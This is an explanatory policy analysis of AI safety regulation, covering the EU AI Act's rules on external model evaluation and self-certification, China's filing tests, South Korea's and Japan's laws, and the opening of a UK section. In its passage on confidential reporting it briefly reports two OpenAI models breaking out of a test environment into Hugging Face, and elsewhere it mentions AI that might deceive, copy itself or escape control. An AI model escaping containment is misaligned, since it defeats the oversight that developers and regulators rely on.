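A company must also protect its models from insiders and from outside groups of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This requirement doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

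### When an outsider must test the model

Besides doing its own evaluations, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. There are two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference may materially increase the risk. Small gains in ability that add no material risk don't count against it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, describes this exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe", which is too generous because the company makes the judgement itself and justifies it to the AI Office. A model released before July 10, 2025 can also serve as the reference even if it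 never went through the Code's full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

This exception should rarely help a company that is releasing its best model yet. Larkfield couldn't use it for biological risk if the new model beat all the older ones at virology, but might use it for manipulation if the new model were no more persuasive.

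The second exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company may go ahead without an outside test, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also explain to the AI Office why it qualified for the exception.

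#### Who qualifies and what they can see

Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They can't depend on the company financially or be under its control. The Code doesn't define how large a fee would make them dependent, so it's unclear whether a small firm that earned most of its income from Larkfield would qualify. No public body licenses evaluators, though the AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published the European Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

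The company must give evaluators "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal signals, its raw outputs, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company must also give evaluators relevant information, such as earlier test results, along with enough computing power and time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

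These evaluators test the model. They don't have to audit whether the company followed its framework, and they don't decide whether it can release the model. Larkfield would have to explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision, but it could disagree with them.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. SB 53 doesn't give researchers these protections.

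### What a signature does in law

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives the provider a recognized way to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for the same duties. Following that standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

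The AI Office will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A signatory can withdraw at any time. A company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The European Commission expects such a company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

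The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either, but they must still comply with Article 55 if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

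### What the regulator gets and what the public gets

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | The model's place on a published list |
| Framework | The full text | A summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | The full text, except what national security law forbids | A summary, if necessary |
| Detailed evaluation records | Available on request for at least ten years | Nothing |
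| Incident reports | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then updates | Nothing |

Signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. They needn't publish a summary of the report for a similarly safe model. In California, a large developer must always publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessments.

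Confidential reporting lets Larkfield give a list of the attacks that get past its filter to an official who is bound to secrecy. The AI Office can also ask for the records behind the 45% score. But journalists, researchers and competitors can't spot a mistake in a document they never see, so catching mistakes depends largely on how carefully the AI Office reads it.

The difference matters less for the largest American developers, because California already requires them to publish. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations falls outside the US state laws, so the EU's summary may be the only account of its safety testing that any law requires.

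Confidential reporting also works only if companies tell the regulator promptly. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breakout from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). His complaint suggests that a public post can reach officials before a confidential report does, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI missed a deadline. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

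### Is the outside-evaluation duty too weak?

While the experts were still drafting the Code, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued that relying on internal tests lets companies design and grade their own tests. Testers have great freedom in how they examine a general-purpose model, so a company has many ways to get the result it wants. EU law already requires outside checks of syringes and boilers, and yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Soder and Oueslati added that outside testing would help small businesses that build products on these models, since these businesses have no power to demand evidence from a large developer.

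They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search for an assessor failed. The final Code comes close, with a search period of 20 business days, but it also exempts similarly safe models and lacks their proposed accreditation scheme. They also wanted outsiders to review a company's risk management as well as its model, whereas the Code leaves the yearly review of the framework to the company.

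A provider could also exploit the exception for a failed search. Suppose Stonebridge advertises for evaluators on time but offers a fee that no good firm would accept. The Code sets no minimum fee, so Stonebridge might release its model without an outside test. The AI Office could reject its explanation, but probably only after the release. A public list of accredited evaluators would make it much harder for Stonebridge to claim that it couldn't find one.

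In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The criticism is fair, because even the duty to notify depends on a company's own count of its computing operations, and an outside evaluator who tests a model for a month doesn't check that count.

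Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that companies make important choices about what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. This is true of disclosure to the public, but signatories must justify their criteria in the framework and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. The paper proposes a standard public list of these choices, which would let outsiders compare companies without learning how to defeat a safeguard.

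### Does the Code go further than the Act?

Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Industry groups also largely considered the final text too restrictive, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

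The wording of Article 55 gives this complaint some support. It requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but not outside evaluators, 20 days of testing time or free access for researchers after release. The Commission replies that the Code imposes no obligations because it is voluntary. That is correct but incomplete. Meta can still argue that good internal testing satisfies the Act, but a company that does not sign the Code may have to compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Code therefore influences what the AI Office expects even from companies that refused it.

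Meta also has a point about uncertainty, since a signatory accepts all these commitments without a guarantee that they are enough. But a company that refuses to sign still faces uncertainty, because Article 55 requires testing that reflects the state of the art, and the company has to work out what that means and persuade the Commission that it complies. The Code is more flexible than Kaplan's remark suggests, because it lets companies choose their own tests and risk levels and excuses them from outside testing if they can't find an evaluator.

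If Meta and the Commission disagreed about whether Article 55 requires outside testing, only the Court of Justice of the European Union could give a definitive answer.

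## When may a provider certify its own AI system in the European Union?

Most companies that sell high-risk AI in the European Union will be able to certify it themselves. Under the AI Act, "high-risk" includes ranking job applicants and scoring people for credit, and the law offers no official outside review for either. Companies that sell face recognition, or AI that keeps a medical device safe, will usually need an outside body's approval.

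The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The certification rules apply to AI systems, the finished products that people use, and add to the rules for general-purpose models. If Larkfield builds a hiring tool on its own model, it must both evaluate the model for systemic risk and certify the tool.

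### Which systems are high-risk

The Act treats a high-risk system much as EU law treats a lift or a toy, so the provider must show that the system meets legal requirements before selling it. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The listed areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs third-party approval under certain EU product laws.

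The second rule has a gap because it depends on product laws that mostly predate the Act. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no outside approval, even when they include diagnostic software whose mistakes could kill a patient. The AI in those devices therefore isn't legally high-risk, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it.

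The Omnibus narrowed the product rule further. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's main procedure. The Commission must instead write similar AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### From risk assessment to CE mark

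The provider must take these steps:

1. Identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use.
2. Test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
3. Write a technical file that describes the design, the data, the tests and how people can oversee the system.
4. Run a quality management system, the company's written procedures for design, testing and monitoring after sale.
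5. Complete a conformity assessment, which checks all of this against the Act.
6. Sign an EU declaration of conformity and take legal responsibility for it.
7. Put the CE mark on the system.
8. Register the system in an EU database, if its use is on the Annex III list.

The CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, shows that the provider declares the product lawful, not that an official has approved it. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the mark also doesn't protect the provider from lawsuits over a defective product.

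If the provider later makes a substantial change to the system, it must repeat the assessment. A system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the start.

### Internal control: a hiring tool

The conformity assessment has two main routes. In internal control (Annex VI), the provider does the assessment itself. In the other (Annex VII), a notified body reviews the provider's work. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires internal control for every use listed in Annex III except biometrics.

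Suppose Larkfield's hiring tool ranks applicants for office jobs. Larkfield identifies a risk that the tool will rank women below equally qualified men. Before testing, it decides that the tool must shortlist qualified men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart. In the first test, the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 22% of the women, so it fails. Larkfield corrects the training data and tests again. The tool now shortlists 30% of the men and 27% of the women, so it passes.

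Larkfield's staff then carry out the internal control. They check that the quality system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical file shows the tool does too, and that Larkfield's design process and monitoring plan match the file. A manager signs the declaration, and Larkfield adds the CE mark, registers the tool and starts selling it.

No one outside Larkfield has seen the tests, and Larkfield chose the five-point limit itself, as it did the 22% trigger for its virology test. It must keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. That authority would be the Commission's AI Office, because Larkfield makes both the tool and the model it runs on. If another company had built the tool on Larkfield's model, a national authority would normally supervise the tool.

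### Review by a notified body: face recognition

Gatewatch, another invented company, sells cameras that identify banned fans at football grounds. It can use internal control only if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards, or common specifications, which the Commission can write if standards are missing. These must cover all the Act's requirements for the system itself. Otherwise, Gatewatch must go to a notified body.

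Gatewatch can choose any notified body with the right designation. If the system were for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a public authority would do the review instead.

The notified body audits Gatewatch's quality system and examines the technical file. Suppose Gatewatch reports in the file that its tests on clear daylight photographs produced one false match per 10,000 faces. At that rate, the cameras would wrongly pick out about five people in a crowd of 50,000. The notified body asks for tests with stadium cameras at night, and must run its own tests if Gatewatch's don't satisfy it. At night the system makes one false match per 1,000 faces, or about 50 people at every game. The notified body can refuse a certificate until Gatewatch fixes the problem.

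A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years. During that time the notified body returns to audit the quality system and can test the product again. The internal control procedure includes no equivalent visits.

If Larkfield sold the same kind of system using its own model, it couldn't choose its assessor, so it couldn't look for a lenient one. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission assigns a notified body to carry it out on the Commission's behalf. Larkfield would still pay that body directly.

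### AI inside products

A company that puts high-risk AI in a medical device, a lift or another regulated product follows the approval procedure for that product, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. This procedure applies even if the product's use is also on the Annex III list.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

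Before the Omnibus, some product procedures let a notified body examine the product without auditing the company's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues argue that examining the product alone doesn't work for AI that keeps learning or that nobody can fully explain, because one inspection can't show how the system will behave later. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have added the audit but dropped the Act's required check of the technical file, so in some cases nobody would have had to test the AI itself. The final law requires both the audit and the file check, which answers most of this criticism.

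| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, or a public authority for systems used by the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions |
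| AI in a product that needs third-party approval | A notified body, unless the product law allows an exception and the provider has followed standards or common specifications for the AI too |

### Why the missing standards matter

The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no limit on false matches. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and reviews the results. If a standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

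From then on, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider can comply without following a standard, but it has to work out what the law requires and justify its interpretation.

The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. To save time, they decided that a standard could skip its final formal vote if an earlier consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The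 first version could therefore be published with faults that reviewers had already noticed.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. The others were still in development that month. iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN 18282* forecasts January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard.

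EN 18286 covers the provider's quality system, not the accuracy, data or security of the AI system. It would help Larkfield with part of its internal control, but it wouldn't let Gatewatch assess its own cameras, because that also requires standards for the system. If the rules applied today, Gatewatch would have to use a notified body.

Whoever writes these standards will therefore influence both how safe a system must be and who may certify it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called in November for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

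### Are there enough notified bodies?

A notified body needs a designation from a national authority before it can assess AI under the Act. Some countries have been slow even to appoint that authority, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. Notified bodies have an interest in faster designation, but the Omnibus also cites delays in national preparations as a reason for postponing the rules.

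The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation by allowing a single application where a product law provides for one. Bodies that already approve products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, provided an authority has checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

This shortcut may not help much. According to the introduction to the Omnibus, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. It could help manufacturers that seek approval early, but by August 2028 the EU will need enough bodies with full AI designations.

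### What the Omnibus delay means

The rules for the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The Omnibus gives providers an extra 16 months for the listed uses and 12 for AI in products.

The delay makes sense for Gatewatch, which would otherwise have needed a notified body when few might be available. It is harder to justify for hiring tools, since Larkfield can complete internal control without a notified body or a harmonised standard. But without standards, Larkfield would have less guidance on how much testing is enough.

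The Omnibus also confirms an exemption for older systems. A provider that sells the first copy of a system before the rules start can keep selling the same design afterwards without an assessment. Larkfield could launch its hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to new customers for years, as long as it made no significant change to the design. Companies update AI products often, so systems may soon lose the exemption, though that depends on how strictly authorities interpret "significant". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the exemption would otherwise cover them.

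### Declaring that a listed system is not high-risk

A provider can avoid the conformity assessment if its system has a use on the Annex III list but poses no significant risk. The system must do something limited, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, or preparing for a decision that it doesn't materially influence. A tool that converts CVs to a standard layout would probably qualify. Larkfield's ranking tool wouldn't, because it profiles people by evaluating their personal data, and the Act always treats a system with a listed use as high-risk if it does this.

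The provider makes this judgement itself. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and give them to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in the EU database. The Omnibus shortened the entry, so the provider still states which exception it relies on but no longer has to summarize its reasons. A rejected applicant or a journalist could therefore find the provider's claim in the database, but not the reasoning they would need to check it.

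The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). Clear examples would help honest providers and make it harder for others to describe a ranking tool as merely preparatory.

### Should sellers judge their own systems?

Internal control is cheap and quick. Larkfield's staff already know how the hiring tool works, and the company doesn't have to pay an assessor or wait for one. If every hiring and credit-scoring tool needed a notified body, their providers would compete with the makers of medical devices for the same scarce experts. Small firms would probably find the fees hardest to pay. Article 43 addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity before it requires them to assess more of the listed uses.

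One objection to self-certification is that Larkfield profits if its tool passes. EU law lets companies certify many ordinary products themselves, but buyers soon complain about a dangerous kettle. Women unfairly rejected by a hiring tool may not complain, because each applicant sees only her own rejection and can't compare it with the others. A poor self-assessment could therefore go unnoticed for years.

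Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control includes only one examination of the quality system, though it takes time to see whether a company follows its own procedures. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors and might gain work if more systems needed outside review. Their point is still a good one, because Larkfield could write excellent monitoring procedures, pass its own assessment and then stop monitoring.

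Notified bodies can also fail, as the scandal over defective French breast implants showed. But the shortage of assessors justifies relying on internal control only for now. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure "or parts thereof" to the other listed uses. The Commission could have a notified body audit Larkfield's quality system every few years, while Larkfield itself continued to assess each new version of the tool. That would require far fewer assessors than a full review of every product.

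## What do China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require?

In China, Larkfield couldn't open an ordinary chatbot to the public until the internet regulator had accepted its safety assessment, whereas in the European Union it could certify its own hiring tool without official approval. South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require much less than China. South Korea has safety duties for the largest models but has postponed most fines. Japan relies on guidance and publicity, and the United Kingdom tests models only if the developer agrees.

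China's rules are strict, but they are mainly meant to control what a model says. They reveal little about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### China: filing before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A provider needs a safety assessment and a filing if its service is open to the public and could shape public opinion or mobilize people, both of which a general chatbot can easily do.

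The rules have no threshold for computing power or revenue, so even a small company with a weak chatbot has to file. A laboratory that uses a very powerful model only for its own research does not have to. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

#### Who decides

A provider applies through the CAC office in its province, and the filing is complete only once the national CAC accepts it. Filing works much more like a licence than a simple notification. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put their own questions to models under review.

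A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model follows an easier process. It registers the app with the local office, which handles the registration itself.

Many providers must also file their algorithms with the national CAC under a separate procedure. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement. The algorithm registry began in March 2022 with recommendation systems, whose providers had ten working days after launch to submit information, including a self-assessment. The people interviewed for ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* repeatedly complained that the procedures were "poorly formalized and constantly changing", so the written rules may not tell applicants everything they need to know.

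Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* reports that providers had filed 796 generative AI services and registered 481 apps or functions in China by the end of February 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 and 955 as of October 31.

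A live product must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. Users can therefore check that a chatbot has been filed or registered, but the public lists don't include its test results.

#### The standard behind the assessment

The CAC's rules don't explain how to test a model. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gave the first detailed instructions in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on November 1, 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated it.

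The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* classes the standard as "recommended", so it isn't binding by itself. But the standard's introduction says it supports filing, registration and testing. A provider that ignored it would have trouble showing its service was safe.

The provider writes its own test questions. The standard sets the minimum numbers and the pass marks:

| What the provider tests | Questions or data available | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
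|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | At least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions with people checking the answers, and 1,000 with software checking them | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
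| Training data, checked by people | All data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | All data of each type | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard. The sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, so a provider has slightly more room to argue for a different approach to them. The numbers are the same as in the 2024 document, except that the 2024 document had separate 90% tests for keyword checks and classification-model checks.

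A company cannot pass both refusal tests by having its chatbot refuse every question about politics, because the second set of questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model has to answer nearly all of these questions, and its answers must be acceptable.

Providers must update the questions at least once a month. They also need a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly, and staff to monitor the service. If a user keeps entering prohibited material, the provider must suspend that user's service. After an important update to the model, the provider must assess it again.

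#### Who does the testing

Under the 2024 document, the provider could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report had to be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. One person could sign in two of these roles. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat the signature rule, but its methods are still meant for both providers and outside evaluators.

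Companies can hire help with a generative AI filing in China fairly cheaply. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* reports quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). A firm that charges so little probably can't investigate an advanced model in much depth.

China combines self-assessment with state approval. This is stronger than self-certification in the EU, because an official can reject the filing before launch. But much of the evidence comes from tests that the company wrote and marked itself. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business helped to draft the standard, alongside universities and state bodies. The companies know the technology well, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass.

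#### What the tests cover

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as invading their privacy or endangering their health;
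- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

A recipe for a biological weapon could count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, so a careful provider might include some questions about weapons, but the standard doesn't require any. It also has no test like the Virology Capabilities Test, or of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

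The pass marks make this gap worse, because they apply to all the risks combined. Suppose Larkfield writes 2,000 questions, of which 50 are designed to make the model promote terrorism. The model fails all 50 and answers everything else well. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 25 of the failures, so the model would score around 97.5% and pass easily.

The refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse were about terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. The model could answer all 12 and still refuse 96% of the sample, just above the pass mark. This kind of average is a poor way to detect rare, disastrous faults, though it is reasonable for common, minor ones.

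Larkfield's missing virus filter might also go unnoticed. The 90% test is applied to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a filter that removed dangerous answers after the model had written them wouldn't affect the score. This is a sensible way to judge the model, but a separate test would be needed to check whether the filter worked on every service.

The 2024 document did mention catastrophic risks. It told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider whether a model could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves out this advice.

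Chinese officials have discussed some of the omitted dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose 2025 version included warnings about loss of control and about AI spreading knowledge of weapons. But that version was guidance, and a provider could complete a filing without measuring either danger.

Other countries could most easily use China's numerical pass marks for harms that a reader can judge from a single answer. Anyone with the rulebook can decide whether a paragraph insults an ethnic group, but the danger of a paragraph about growing viruses depends on the reader's intentions and existing knowledge. China's experience shows that a state can make providers of more than a thousand services run a standard test, but not that such a test would work for catastrophic risk.

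#### What changed in 2026

The CAC enforced AI rules more actively in 2026, mostly those on labelling AI-generated content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) also attributes the tougher enforcement to labelling rules and new sector-specific rules.

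In September the CAC published version 3.0 of the governance framework, which extends to AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills. A draft standard from July would grade AI applications by risk and have companies reassess the grade as an application changes. The filing system now also covers new kinds of products. The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion.

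China's Supreme People's Court has also given guidance on lawsuits, under which a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The more autonomous the system, the more care the court expects from developers and providers compared with users.

#### Sanctions

Under China's Interim Measures, officials punish a provider according to whichever law it has broken, such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law. If no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Some violations can lead to criminal charges.

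Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to deal with prohibited content. A large company could afford that and would probably worry more about losing access to the Chinese market, which the CAC can threaten without first going to court.

In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. That doubt is reasonable for the rules on training data, which would take a long time to inspect, but less convincing for the refusal tests, since an official can check those by asking the chatbot questions.

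### South Korea: safety duties with few fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider management duties for high-impact systems. A system can fall under more than one set, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

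#### The largest models

The safety duties are in Article 32 of the Act. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the ministry's draft notice set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the US state laws, and added risk-based criteria. A model that crosses the threshold is therefore not necessarily covered. In December 2025, the ministry said it would adopt the main decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

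A developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the ministry. It doesn't have to publish the results or hire an outside evaluator.

Larkfield's model is over the compute threshold, so these duties would apply if the model also met the risk criteria. Larkfield would then have to report to the ministry on how it had handled the virus risk. It could describe the filter in that report, but no outsider would have to check that the filter was running.

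#### High-impact AI and voluntary certification

High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. It covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. The company decides whether its system qualifies and can ask the ministry to confirm its decision.

Larkfield's hiring tool would probably qualify. Larkfield would need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the tool's results, protection for users, human oversight and records of what it had done. The Act also encourages companies to assess a system's effect on basic rights, but only requires them to make an effort.

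Certification is voluntary too. Under the Act, providers of high-impact AI should try to get their systems tested or certified in advance, and public bodies should give priority to certified products. Companies that hope to sell to the government therefore have a stronger commercial reason to get certified than those that sell only to private employers. The ministry also plans to offer advice and money for certification and impact assessments, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

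#### Sanctions and the grace period

Fines in South Korea can't exceed 30 million won, about $20,000, and the authorities prefer to order a correction first, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for a fine that include failing to appoint a local representative when the law requires one, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. A company can also be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

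If a developer breaches the safety duties for large models, the ministry must first order it to fix the problem or suspend the system, and can fine it only if it disobeys. A fine of 30 million won is a little over five minutes of revenue for Larkfield, which takes in $2 billion a year. The order itself could cost a company much more, but one willing to defy the government openly would face only the fine under this Act.

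The ministry will generally postpone both investigations and these fines during a grace period of at least a year, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. It makes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. If Larkfield's missing filter hadn't hurt anyone, the ministry would probably not investigate it before 2027.

The case for the grace period is that companies need time to understand a new law, especially one whose detailed rules came out shortly before it took effect. The ministry has set up a help desk and issued guidelines, including one on the safety of advanced AI. It rejected requests to suspend the duties, so they are still legally binding.

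Critics doubt that this makes much difference. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach, and quotes official documents that compare the effect of the grace period to a moratorium. The article calls the grace period "multi-year", although the ministry has announced only a minimum of one year. Its main point still holds, and may apply after the grace period too, because with a maximum fine this low the law will depend on companies' willingness to cooperate.

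### Japan: guidance and publicity

Japan's approach is openly cooperative. Its AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. The Act established an AI policy headquarters that is led by the Prime Minister and includes the whole cabinet. It doesn't set a compute threshold or require companies to test their models, publish results or hire auditors. A comparison by Tech Jack Solutions, which sells compliance tools, lists mandatory filing before launch in China but none in Japan, and describes Japan's approach as "soft law".

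The Act gives companies one general duty, to cooperate with the government's AI measures. The government must write guidelines that fit international norms. It must also study cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and can respond with guidance, advice and information.

Ignoring any of this carries no fine. The government has indicated that it could publicly name a company in a serious case, though the Act doesn't describe a separate procedure for doing so. Criminal, copyright, personal data and other laws still apply to AI and have their own penalties.

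Suppose Japanese officials learned that Larkfield's business service was running without its virus filter. They could ask Larkfield for an explanation, advise it to switch the filter on and, if it refused, tell the public. Publicity might be more effective than a Korean fine, because Larkfield's business customers could leave. But it works only if the company cares about its reputation in Japan and someone discovers the problem. The Act does not require Larkfield to test the filter or report the fault.

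Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024. It has published guides to evaluating models and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers can use them to design better tests, but the institute doesn't license models or certify them as safe.

This approach costs companies little and lets the government change its advice quickly. But careful and careless developers have the same legal duties, and officials may not be able to tell them apart.

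### The United Kingdom: tests by agreement

The United Kingdom has no law that requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, though its AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most experienced government testers of these models.

#### What the institute can do

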